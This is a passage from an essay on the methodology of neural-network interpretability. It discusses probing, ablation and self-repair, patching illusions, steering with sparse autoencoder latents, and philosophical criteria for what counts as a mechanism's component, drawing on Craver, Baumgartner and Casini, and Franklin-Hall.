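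Millière and Buckner use a pond to illustrate how a system can carry information without using it. If you throw in block letters that spell a word, someone with the right equipment might be able to work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond does nothing with that information.

Two studies from 2021, both cited by Hu and colleagues, showed this for language models. Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as tense didn't help with the task. Probes could still read the property from the models' activations. Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how much worse it predicted words. How accurately a probe could detect a property was a poor guide to how much removing it hurt the predictions.

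Newer work has also found that a feature can be detectable without affecting a model's behavior. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) describe a model in which a linear probe can detect the moral framing of a text. The direction that encodes the framing is nearly orthogonal to the one that determines the model's moral judgments, and the framing has no measurable effect on those judgments.

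Scores computed from recorded activity can also mislead people who are looking for latents to steer with. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares one such coefficient with the measured effect of steering along the highest-scoring directions. The coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effect. It also had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases, depending on the setting, and 50% is no better than chance. Selecting the most extreme scores probably makes the mismatch look worse than it is for ordinary directions, but people searching for features select scores in this way. An attribution score predicted the right sign in at least 379 of 380 of the same cases.

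An intervention can show that a part is relevant to a behaviour, but the part's role is harder to establish because many different roles can produce the same change in behaviour. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation the part is supposed to perform and predicting where its effects should appear. For an attention head that supposedly controls which name later heads ignore, an experimenter should predict a change in where those later heads attend, as well as in the final answer.

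### When the rest of the system responds

An ablation shows what a network does without a part, which isn't always the same as what the part was contributing. Suppose a head adds 2 to a model's preference for the right answer and everything else adds 3. Removing the head should lower the total from 5 to 3. But if later heads respond by adding an extra 1.5, the total falls only to 4.5, and the measured drop of 0.5 is a quarter of the head's real contribution.

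When researchers ablate one part of a model, other parts can compensate, which is called *self-repair*. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the name that hasn't been repeated. When they ablated the attention heads that copy the name, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads took over. In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found partial compensation after ablating individual heads in several models, though the amount varied considerably between inputs. A weak effect after ablation is therefore poor evidence that a head is unimportant.

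An intervention can also make a part seem essential when it is not. Timothy Otchy and colleagues (2015) studied Nif, a brain region in zebra finches that sends signals to HVC, a region that controls song. Suddenly silencing Nif severely disrupted the birds' songs. Permanently destroying it also disrupted the songs at first, but they recovered within days. Someone who ran only the first experiment would have concluded that Nif is essential for singing.

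The two results disagree because HVC had adapted to receiving input from Nif. When that input stopped suddenly, HVC itself malfunctioned, and its activity returned to normal over the following days. The sudden silencing therefore disrupted a second region as well as the one the researchers meant to test. But a permanent lesion can also mislead, because the brain may recover by performing the lost region's function in another way.

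Ablation in a neural network resembles the sudden silencing more closely. Later layers learned their weights with the part in place, and those weights don't change after the ablation. If an experimenter sets a head's output to zero when it is normally far from zero, some of the damage may come from later layers receiving inputs that never occurred in training. Replacing the output with its average reduces this problem. Self-repair happens within a single run of the network, as later parts respond to the altered activation.

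Intervening on several parts at once can reveal redundancy that single interventions miss. In a 2016 experiment that Hu and colleagues describe, Nuo Li and colleagues silenced part of the motor cortex in mice that were waiting to make a movement. When they briefly silenced one side, its preparatory activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the wait ended. Apparently, each side could maintain the movement plan and restore it in the other.

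### A patch that wakes a dormant pathway

Ablation can miss a part that matters. Patching a direction can have the reverse problem, because it may produce exactly the expected change through a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how with a network of three hidden units. It turns an input $x$ into the activation $(x, 0, x)$, and then computes

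$$y = 0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3 = x.$$

The network copies its input to its output. The first unit varies with the input but is *disconnected* because it has no outgoing connections. The second is *dormant* because it is always zero, though it would affect the output if it changed. Only the third appears to carry the signal.

Now patch from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units, $v = (0.71, 0.71, 0)$. The activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Patching measures how far apart they are along $v$ and moves the second activation by that distance:

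$$(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1).$$

The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the input had been 5, but the third unit still holds 1. The disconnected unit supplies the difference between the inputs, and the patch carries that difference over to the dormant unit, which changes the output. Patching either of those two units alone would not change the output.

Real networks can have many dimensions of activity that can't affect anything downstream. In GPT-2 Small, each layer has a block of 3,072 neurons whose combined output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity can have no such effect.

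Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the name task that Wang and colleagues had studied. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this signal to determine which name to copy. The block of neurons in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in the desired way. They ran it on these neurons and, for comparison, on the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

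| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the layer 8 neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the layer 8 neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

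A fall of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. The direction in the neurons has a sizeable effect, but the effect shrinks when the disconnected part is removed. Patching all the neurons slightly *strengthens* the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passes the same checks easily. It lies close to the direction that most strongly shifts the attention of the heads that copy the name (cosine similarity 0.78), which is some evidence of its role.

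In another test, Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random ones and still found a direction with a stronger effect than the original. The random weights contained nothing learned in training, so finding such a direction can't show that the trained layer represented name position.

The same problem affects attempts to locate facts. Makelov and colleagues found directions in a larger GPT-2 model that made it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but copying all the neurons in the same layer barely moved the model towards Rome. This may explain an earlier finding that researchers can edit a fact in layers where the model doesn't seem to store it.

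### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for an illusion also rejects good directions. They apply it to the third unit in the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the obviously correct direction. This direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a component that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and one that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the second component alone, from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1, gives an output of 1.8. This removes 80% of the unit's effect, so the unit would also count as illusory under this test.

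They also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The patch changed only 4.2% of answers, whereas successful uses of DAS in their own work often reach about 85%. A percentage fall in preference can exaggerate a patch's effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half but the answer stays the same. In the experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so it could succeed without generalising.

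Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the complaint about small effects, pointing out that several components usually contribute to the same answer and that three with an effect of this size would be enough to change it. They had also tested the name direction on sentences with new names and templates.

More fundamentally, Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". If the effect were well established, they would see it as "evidence of latent causal structure". The network contains a pathway that can change the output in this way. In the toy network, the choice of which units to call disconnected and dormant is also partly arbitrary. Makelov and colleagues agree about the toy network, and show that rotating its hidden units makes the supposedly illusory direction take the place of the faithful one.

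Wu and colleagues are right that losing the disconnected part doesn't by itself prove an illusion. But their example doesn't explain why patching all the neurons in layer 8 of GPT-2 didn't shift the output toward the wrong name at all, even though it transfers everything the layer would have passed on for the other input. The dispute is partly about what the researcher wants to know. A patch can show what the network is capable of doing, which may be enough for someone who wants to change its behaviour, but explaining its ordinary behaviour requires knowing whether it uses the pathway when nobody is intervening.

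Tanyel and Ayvaz turn the comparison with the whole activation into a general check. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two activations, and let $w$ describe how the output responds to small changes. To a first approximation, copying the whole activation changes the output by $w \cdot \Delta$, and copying only the part along a unit direction $d$ changes it by $(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$. If $\Delta$ is (4, 0) and $w$ is (1, 3), the whole activation has an effect of 4. The direction (0.71, 0.71) has an effect of 8, and the direction at right angles to it has an effect of −4. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole when the rest has the opposite effect. Training that rewards large effects will tend to select such a part.

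Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions in six small models with a standard DAS objective. At 16,489 of 18,221 sites, where a site is one region of the text at one layer, the directions had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz could measure this excess most exactly in the last activation before the output, where copying the whole activation has the same effect as changing the whole input. There the learned directions overshot the true effect by a typical factor of 1.6 to 3.0, depending on the model. When the researchers changed only the training objective, so that it rewarded matching the true effect instead of exceeding it, the typical error was 3%.

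Tanyel and Ayvaz give the example of a film review containing the verb "cherished". In a small Qwen model, copying the whole activation at that verb in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of changing the entire input, and copying one learned direction had 86%. Much of the learned direction's effect came from later heads attending more to the verb. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention at its original values, that effect fell to about 9% as well.

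Tanyel and Ayvaz's check measures the size of an effect, so it can't catch every case. It misses the one in the three-unit network, where intervening on either the whole activation or the suspect direction changes the output from 1 to 5. The check also can't establish whether an unused pathway should be called an illusion, and they don't claim that it can.

### Activations outside the normal range

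Craver's fourth criterion, plausibility, excludes parts that exist only in contrived experiments. In the toy network, the second unit is always zero, so the activation (3, 2, 1) occurs only when an intervention produces it. A natural way to apply the criterion to networks is to check whether an intervention keeps activations within the range the model normally produces.

Many interventions produce activations outside a network's normal range. Suppose the activations for one class of input fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first entry of the activation (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc, although each of its entries is normal. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that something like this must eventually happen for most shapes that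 normal activations might form. They also found activations outside the normal distribution after three common procedures: patching with average differences, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and DAS.

A change can leave the normal range without causing a problem, for example if it lies entirely in directions that later layers ignore. Grant and colleagues reserve the word *pernicious* for changes that activate hidden pathways, or that alter the network's behaviour in ways the experimenter hasn't tested. They add that whether a change is harmful depends on the claim being made, since a change that doesn't affect a layer's output could still mislead someone studying the layer's individual neurons.

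A harder problem is that distance from normal activations may not reveal the pernicious cases. Liu and Chen (2026) tested this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so switching them off showed which interventions depended on them.

They then asked whether successful interventions that worked for the wrong reason, by using a planted pathway, lay further from normal activations than those that didn't use one. Their score is the chance that a distance measure correctly ranks a random pair with one intervention of each kind, so 0.5 is guessing. For choosing between "he" and "she", two standard distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the interventions that used the planted pathway were, if anything, closer to normal.

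Liu and Chen got better results by looking further downstream. They restricted each later neuron to the values it takes in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 at identifying interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual values. On the three larger models, scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when every neuron stayed within its usual values and only the combination was abnormal. More elaborate versions of the test improved these scores somewhat, but not reliably.

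These pathways were artificial, and those in ordinary models may be rarer or harder to reach. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal values. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, the figure was about 30% on one task with one kind of search, which Liu and Chen had deliberately kept away from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Searching for an effect also makes an intervention more likely to work through such a pathway. When they trained DAS on models with planted pathways that were visible in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task came mainly through those pathways.

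### How well does steering with latents work?

Sparse autoencoder latents are attractive partly because researchers can steer models with them. If turning up a latent labelled "baseball" makes a model write about baseball, that seems to be causal evidence for the label. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of steering with other ways of getting a model to include a concept. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the labels of existing autoencoders for Gemma 2. Another language model then gave the steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text that just repeats "baseball" scores zero.

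Prompting did best, with an average score of about 0.89. Steering with latents scored about 0.17. A very simple alternative, the difference between the average activations for texts with and without the concept, scored higher, at about 0.24.

These results concern typical latents with automatic labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that better selection and labelling make a large difference. They matched latents to the tags that users give their posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They then discarded latents with little influence on the output, a step that Arad and colleagues had already found useful, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a separate steering strength for each. With these changes, steering performed almost as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains few parameters and had scored about 0.6 in *AxBench*, but it remained below prompting.

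Both results can be right, because the first concerns what to expect from a latent picked from a list by its label, and the second concerns what a carefully chosen latent can do. An autoencoder may therefore contain some latents that are useful for controlling a model's behaviour, even if most are not.

For choosing units of analysis, though, comparing a latent's direction with random directions is more informative than comparing it with a prompt. A prompt changes activations throughout the network, so its success doesn't show whether one latent is a real part. Random directions test whether the latent's direction does anything that a random one wouldn't. This matters because experimenters often push hard enough that any direction might have an effect. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), one test adds a vector of length 1,000 to activations in a Qwen model. Those activations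 have an average length of about 840 while the model is writing its answer, and the push makes them more than 50% longer. A change that large might alter the output whatever its direction, so the experiment includes up to 50 random directions at the same strength.

Comparing a latent with random directions of equal length controls for the size of the intervention, but not for how the latent was selected. If someone searches thousands of latents for the best match to "baseball", a fair comparison would also search thousands of random directions. Korznikov and colleagues came closer to this comparison with their restricted autoencoders, whose latents were about as good for editing the model's answers as those of fully trained ones. On that measure, a successful edit was not evidence that full training had found better units.

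## When does a part belong to the mechanism of a given behaviour?

Even if intervening on a part has a real effect, the part may not belong to the mechanism being explained. Craver added the relevance criterion to exclude parts like a nerve cell's DNA, which is real but irrelevant to the shape of the action potential.

### Craver's two-way test

Craver's test for relevance is mutual manipulability. A part is relevant to a behaviour of the whole system if, under the conditions that the explanation is about,

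1. some change to what the part does changes what the whole does, and
2. some change to what the whole does changes what the part does.

Sodium channels pass both halves of the test. Blocking them changes the action potential (upward, from part to whole), and injecting current to make the cell fire changes their conductance (downward, from whole to part). DNA fails the downward half. A cell without DNA would eventually run out of channels and stop firing, but firing doesn't rewrite the cell's DNA.

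Each half excludes parts that the other would include. When someone performs a mental task, more blood flows to the brain regions involved, so blood flow passes the downward half. Craver rules it out because preventing the increase wouldn't stop the person from performing the task. The heart passes the upward half, because it has to beat for anyone to complete a word from its first few letters, but it fails the downward half, and Craver treats it as a background condition. *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2017) adds the example of a moving car's ashtray, which fails both halves.

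| Part and behaviour | Does changing the part change the behaviour? | Does the part change with the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium channels, action potential | Yes | Yes |
| Extra blood flow, mental task | No | Yes |
| Heartbeat, completing a word | Yes | No |
| Ashtray, moving car | No | No |

Craver's official wording covers only the first and last rows. A part is relevant if it passes both halves of the test and irrelevant if it fails both. But he also used the test to exclude blood flow, which fails only one half. Craver, Glennan and Povich later wrote in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021) that the test leaves such mixed cases undecided.

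### Can anyone change a whole without changing its parts?

The main objection concerns the downward half. Craver explained "changing" with Woodward's definition of an intervention, under which an intervention on one thing may affect another only through the first. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016) argue in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* that no intervention on a whole can meet this condition for the parts that make up its behaviour.

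They use the example of a mimosa, a plant whose leaves fold when someone touches them. Certain cells suddenly release potassium, lose pressure and collapse, and this is what the folding consists of. Suppose a touch changes both the folding and the potassium release. There are three possible causal arrangements:

- the touch causes the folding, which causes the potassium release;
- the touch causes the potassium release, which causes the folding;
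- the touch causes each of them by its own route.

The first two arrangements require a whole and its own part to stand in a causal relation. Most mechanists reject this because they think a cause must be distinct from its effect, and Craver and Bechtel had themselves argued that causes act only within a level. In the third arrangement, the touch reaches the potassium by a route that bypasses the folding, so the touch isn't an intervention on the folding in Woodward's sense. The same argument applies to every mechanism. A whole can't behave differently unless at least one of its parts does, so if a part had to pass Craver's test to be a component, no mechanism would have components.

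One way out is to accept that wholes and parts cause each other, as the philosopher Bert Leuridan does, but every mechanism would then contain causal loops that act instantaneously. Another is to relax the definition of an intervention, as Woodward later did, so that an intervention on something may also change whatever makes it up. Baumgartner and Casini reply that the experiment then loses its value as evidence. If the touch changes both the folding and the potassium release, the results fit equally well with a model in which the two merely share a cause. Beate Krickel, another philosopher, points out that the relaxed definition is also circular, because one must already know that the potassium release helps to make up the folding to know that the definition permits the experiment.

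The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini thinks something must be wrong with the objection, since scientists carry out such experiments all the time. In *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, he suggests that an experimenter who "manipulates the whole" really changes its input, which then affects the parts.

### Matched experiments between levels

Craver, Glennan and Povich develop Craver's idea by turning its two halves into three experiments. They describe a behaviour as a process that runs from an input to an output, such as a roundworm backing away after a tap on the head. The tap excites touch-sensitive neurons, including ALML, and signals pass through other neurons to the muscles.

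| Experiment | In the worm | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit the part and supply the input | Remove ALML, tap the head and see whether the worm still reverses | Whether the process needs the part |
| Stimulate the part | Send current into ALML and see whether the worm reverses | Whether the part can produce the output |
| Supply the input and record the part | Tap the head and record from ALML as the worm reverses | Whether the input drives the part when the output occurs |

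The tap comes before the neuron fires and the reversal comes after, so each of these experiments tests an ordinary causal relation between distinct events, and none requires a whole to act on its own part.

Craver and colleagues add a matching condition, which requires the part to do the same kind of thing in all the experiments, with values in overlapping ranges. Suppose a tap makes a neuron fire in rhythmic bursts, and an experimenter then makes the worm turn by driving the neuron at a steady 80 spikes a second. She might describe both as "activating" the neuron, but she hasn't shown that the bursts do anything. The values must also overlap. Brushing the worm's head makes the neuron ALML fire faster but can't kill it, whereas extreme stimulation can.

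If a part passes all three experiments and the values match, Craver and colleagues conclude that it lies causally between the input and the output. They call this *causal betweenness* and think relevance consists of it.

Craver and colleagues don't claim that every component will pass their tests. Either of a person's kidneys can keep the blood plasma at the right concentration, so removing one may make no measurable difference. Another exception is a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fitting that holds the spindle between the pedals. Without it the rider can't pedal the bicycle, but pedalling doesn't change it, and nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating it. Craver and colleagues still count the bracket as a component, and say that every mechanism they know of depends on stable structures like it.

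### Is causal betweenness enough?

In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) argue that the new account gives up what made the old one interesting. Craver had treated the relation between a behaviour and its components as non-causal. The new account treats it as a kind of causation, so finding components means finding the causes between an input and an output, for which other methods already exist. The new test also can't exclude anything. Blood flow and the bicycle bracket both fail it, but failing doesn't rule out either as a component.

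Craver and colleagues would accept much of this description, since they call relevance a kind of causal mediation and offer their test only as a sufficient condition. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, agrees that they have avoided the original objection by reducing constitution to causal mediation, but doesn't think the reduction undermines mechanistic research.

A more damaging criticism is that a part can pass the test even though it never carries any influence from the input to the output. Baumgartner and Casini show this with a small system whose connections depend on background conditions. In a simplified version, the part responds to the input only at night and affects the output only by day, when it is active regardless of the input. The input therefore affects the output only through a second pathway. An experimenter who inhibits and stimulates the part by day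 will see the output change. If she then supplies the input at night, she will see both the part and the output respond. The part takes the same values in both experiments, so they match and the part passes the test.

Baumgartner and Casini recommend an existing test that avoids the mistake. The experimenter changes the input while holding the other pathway at the value it would have had without the change. If the output still responds under the same background conditions, the influence must travel through the part.

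They also raise the problem of the bicycle bracket. Pedalling doesn't affect the bracket, so it is hard to see how it could lie *causally* between pedalling and moving. If it counts as a component because the process depends on it, gravity and road friction should count too. Craver's original test could exclude gravity and friction because they aren't parts of the bicycle, but the new version no longer requires a component to be part of a larger thing that acts.

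Craver, Glennan and Povich don't seem to have published a reply. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, raises a separate objection, that their account leaves only chains of activities at some lowest level, with no higher levels. Aizawa, in *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies*, considers how they might reply. They could say that they still distinguish a level of inputs and outputs from a level of parts. They could also say that they are offering a coherent test, not describing what scientists do, although Aizawa thinks this would make the test less interesting to philosophers of science.

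### Inferring relevance from failed attempts to separate

Baumgartner and Casini's own account, No De-Coupling, turns the original objection into a definition. If nobody can change a behaviour without changing some of the parts that make it up, this inseparability may be what distinguishes components from other things. They propose that a set of parts makes up a behaviour if

1. the parts lie within the behaviour in space and time;
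2. every cause of the behaviour also changes at least one part in the set;
3. this would stop being true if any part were dropped from the set;
4. it stays true however many further causes of the behaviour we consider.

The third condition is needed to exclude parts like a car's air conditioning. Starting the engine starts both the air conditioning and the car, so the two often change together. But a set of parts that already includes the engine can track changes in the car's movement without the air conditioning. On this account, both kidneys are components and the bicycle bracket isn't.

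No single experiment can establish that a set of parts meets the fourth condition. Investigators have to keep looking for a cause that changes the behaviour without changing any part in the set. If they find one, the set fails the condition, though any of its members might still belong to another set that qualifies. If they repeatedly fail to find one, they can infer that the parts make up the behaviour, because that would explain the failures. A model in which the behaviour and the parts merely share causes would fit the same data but would not explain the failures.

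*Constitutive relevance in interlevel experiments* (2020) argues that this account describes research on memory better than Craver's does. Piccinini thinks the account has the same fault for which the paper criticises Craver's. When someone pushes a shopping cart, a single push moves both the cart and the groceries in it. Krickel replies that Woodward's theory relates variables rather than objects, so two variables mean two paths even if there is only one push.

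Aizawa agrees that scientists often infer relevance from what would best explain their results, and points out that they may do so without any experiment between levels. In one experiment, Hodgkin and Huxley held a nerve fibre's voltage fixed and changed the solution around it. The early current flowed inward when the solution contained sodium, outward when it didn't, and inward again when they put the sodium back. They couldn't measure the movement of sodium ions directly, so they inferred it from the currents and from what they knew about sodium's charge and concentration.

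### The two-way test in a network

Researchers can carry out both halves of Craver's test on a neural network. For the upward half, they ablate or patch a part and measure the behaviour. For the downward half, they change the input so that the behaviour occurs or doesn't, and record the part's activity.

Suppose a toy network replies in the language of the prompt. It has three units, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and replies in French if $a - b$ is above zero and in English otherwise. Unit $c$ copies $a$ but has no outgoing connections.

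| Unit | Value on a French prompt | Value on an English prompt | Effect of setting it to zero | Effect of patching its French value into the English run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 3 | 1 | Always replies in English | Replies in French |
| $b$ | 2 | 2 | Always replies in French | None |
| $c$ | 3 | 1 | None | None |

Unit $b$ passes the upward half and fails the downward half. Without it, the network replies to English prompts in French, but its value doesn't change with the prompt. It resembles the bicycle bracket because it sets the threshold that $a$ has to exceed. Unit $c$, like blood flow in the brain, passes the downward half and fails the upward half, so $a$ is the only unit that passes both.

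The choice of intervention affects which of these units a researcher finds. If she sets units to zero, she finds both $a$ and $b$. If she replaces them with their average values, she misses $b$, because its average is the value it already has. Whether that is a mistake depends on what she wants to explain. Unit $a$ explains why the reply changes with the prompt, but she also needs $b$ to explain why a value of 1 isn't enough to produce French.

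Patching a part's value from one prompt into another changes the output only if the part differs between the prompts and that difference affects the output, so it tests both conditions at once. If the two prompts share the same background conditions, patching also avoids the problem with the part that responds to the input only at night and affects the output only by day. The patched value would not affect the output at night, and the patch would change nothing by day because the part then has the same value with or without the input.

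Matching is also easier with patching than with steering, because a patched value comes from a real run, whereas a steering vector can push a part far beyond any recorded value. This protection is weaker when researchers patch along a direction instead of replacing a whole part. In the three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues, such a patch can activate a unit that is otherwise always zero.

The kidney problem remains, but patching in both directions can help. Suppose either of two units is enough to make a network reply in French. Putting one unit's English value into a French run has no effect, because the other unit still produces French, but putting its French value into an English run changes the reply to French. Baumgartner and Casini are right that, in principle, either an inhibiting or a stimulating experiment alone could establish that a part affects the output. In practice, a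 researcher doesn't know in advance which will work, so it is worth trying both.

The original objection matters less here, because a researcher changes the prompt, which isn't made up of the network's units. It still applies when she compares two overlapping parts. If she steers along a direction that includes a neuron, the neuron's value will change, but this isn't evidence that the direction *causes* the neuron to do anything, because the two changes are the same change described in two ways.

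No De-Coupling is harder to apply. Researchers usually measure a network's behaviour by its output, which the last activation completely determines. Every change in the output therefore comes with a change in that activation, so the activation meets the second condition by itself, and the third condition seems to exclude every earlier head and neuron. Defining the behaviour as the whole process rather than its output could avoid this, but researchers would then need another way to measure when the behaviour had changed.

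Researchers who can read and set every activation still have to infer whether a part is relevant. A part that has no effect on a thousand pairs of prompts might have one on the next pair, so it is easier to show that a part is relevant than that it isn't. A part can also pass both halves of the test without being a sensible unit. In the toy network, $a$ and $c$ treated as a single part would pass every test that $a$ passes, and Franklin-Hall argues that arbitrary pieces of a nerve cell can pass Craver's test too.

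## Do the criteria rule out arbitrary slices?

Franklin-Hall's main example of an arbitrary piece is a quarter of a neuron. The phenomenon is again that the cell releases transmitter at one end after receiving it at the other. According to the textbooks, transmitter binds to receptors, which open and let in sodium. The change in voltage opens nearby sodium channels, more sodium enters, and a wave of openings travels along the cell. At the far end, calcium enters, and small sacs of transmitter fuse with the membrane and release it outside the cell.

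We could cut a neuron crosswise into four chunks of equal length and give each chunk two states, resting and excited. Transmitter excites the first chunk, each chunk excites the next, and the last one releases transmitter. This description is true, and the relations are causal, since keeping the second chunk at rest would keep the third at rest. But the model wouldn't teach anyone how a neuron works.

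Franklin-Hall calls the fault a *carving error* and distinguishes it from a mistake about causes. Suppose the transmitter also makes the membrane vibrate slightly when it binds, and the vibration has no further effect. A model in which the vibration causes calcium to enter would be false, and any decent theory of causation would exclude it. The quarter-neuron model contains no mistake about causes, so something other than a theory of causation has to exclude it.

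### Quarter-neurons and Craver's criteria

Robust detectability doesn't rule out arbitrary slices, because no device detects parts as such. An electron micrograph of a cell records the density of the material at each point, and a biologist decides which patches of the picture to count as one channel. If we instead ask whether several devices can detect a part's *properties*, quarter-neurons pass. For example, an electrode and a voltage-sensitive dye could both reveal whether the third quarter of a neuron is excited.

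Quarters of a neuron meet the intervenability and plausibility criteria just as easily. An experimenter can inject current into the second quarter to excite the third, and every healthy neuron has four quarters. The quarters also meet both conditions of mutual manipulability, since damaging the second quarter stops the neuron from releasing transmitter, and applying transmitter to the neuron excites the second quarter. Franklin-Hall gets the same result whether "changing the part" means changing its input or changing how it responds to that input. The matching condition that Craver, Glennan and Povich added later wouldn't change this result, because an injected current can put the second quarter in the same excited state as a normal signal does.

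She thinks stability is more promising, but the criterion has to require the right amount. Requiring only some stable properties excludes nothing, since even quarter-neurons have some. If the criterion required the most stable properties, only the basic constituents of physics would qualify, because proteins lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity and membranes break up if the pressure changes enough. New mechanists can't accept that, because they think biologists explain things well with proteins and membranes.

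Under her compromise, a part is a component if the properties that contribute to the behaviour being explained stay the same in all the conditions in which that behaviour stays the same. If neurons went on releasing transmitter at a temperature that destroyed their receptors, the receptors couldn't explain the release at that temperature. At first this criterion seems to exclude quarter-neurons, since a quarter-neuron changes in some way whenever any of its molecules changes.

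But the compromise covers only the properties that contribute to the behaviour, and a quarter-neuron's ability to pass on excitation is very stable. Suppose the second quarter has 1,000 sodium channels and needs 300 of them to pass on the signal. It still works after a toxin disables 200, so it is more stable than any one of those channels. Franklin-Hall mentions such redundancy as a complication for her proposal. Denying that "able to pass on excitation" is a proper property for a piece of a cell would require a theory of good properties, which she points out the mechanists haven't provided.

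### Replies on behalf of the mechanists

Craver wrote his list of criteria mainly to expose fictional parts, as Franklin-Hall acknowledges in a footnote, and quarter-neurons aren't fictional. But the carving problem remains unsolved. Craver also contrasts components with the pieces one gets by slicing or dicing a mechanism, so he needs some way to tell them apart.

Another option is to let scientists decide which parts count. Machamer, Darden and Craver wrote in 2000 that components are the parts that a scientist, research group or field accepts as relatively fundamental or unproblematic. Biologists accept channels but not quarter-neurons. Franklin-Hall compares this to the cynic's definition of a species as any group that taxonomists recognise as a species. That definition may produce the right list, but it leaves out what taxonomists are looking for. Deferring to scientists helps even less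 with neural networks, where researchers still disagree about which parts to accept.

In *On the Activities and Parts of the Mechanisms of Life*, Kalewold (2021) tries to justify scientists' choices instead of just reporting them. The paper first argues that two more recent lists of conditions fail. Glennan's 2017 list requires parts to have a location, stable causal powers and parts of their own, and quarter-neurons have all of these. Kaiser's 2018 list comes closer, because she connects a part's robustness with whether it appears in different mechanisms in different organisms. But if good parts are those that appear in mechanisms, and mechanisms consist of good parts, the definition is circular.

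Kalewold's solution is to require that a good part also belong to the *explanatory mosaic*, a web of explanatory relations that a science has established, including some that aren't about mechanisms. For example, feathers grow from follicles, and changes in follicles over evolutionary time explain changes in the form of feathers. Biologists can also trace how neurons evolved and what advantage they give the animals that have them. Quarter-neurons have no comparable place in biology. *Good Parts and the Explanatory Mosaic of Science* (2022) gives a short version of the same proposal.

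Quarter-neurons may lack such explanations only because nobody has looked for them. The first quarter of a neuron contains its dendrites, the branches that receive signals, and dendrites certainly evolved. But the first quarter is very different in different cells. In a motor neuron that runs from the spine to the foot, it includes the cell body and perhaps 25 centimetres of fibre, whereas in a small neuron in the brain it may be nothing but dendrites. About the only thing we can say of both is that they pass on excitation. By contrast, most of what biologists learn about a sodium channel in one cell also applies to the same channel in the next. So it matters how much we can learn about a part, as well as how reliably it keeps the few properties in the model.

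Kalewold's condition is harder to apply to neural networks because researchers have no established web of explanations to fit the parts into, and a latent has no ancestors. The nearest substitutes are probably a part's history during training and its counterparts in other networks.

### Rotating a layer

Bad divisions are even easier to produce in a neural network, because its parts don't have to be chunks of anything. Suppose a layer's activation is the vector $h$, and the next step multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Multiplying by its transpose, $Q^T$, undoes this, so $Q^TQ$ leaves every vector as it was, and

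$$Wh = W(Q^TQ)h = (WQ^T)(Qh).$$

We can therefore describe the layer as having activation $h$ and weights $W$, or activation $Qh$ and weights $WQ^T$, with the same output. If the previous step computes $h$ as $Ux$, we can rewrite that step too, since $Qh = (QU)x$. There are infinitely many choices of $Q$, and each gives a new set of coordinates that we could treat as parts.

For example, take $h = (5, 10)$, $W = (2, 1)$ and

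$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

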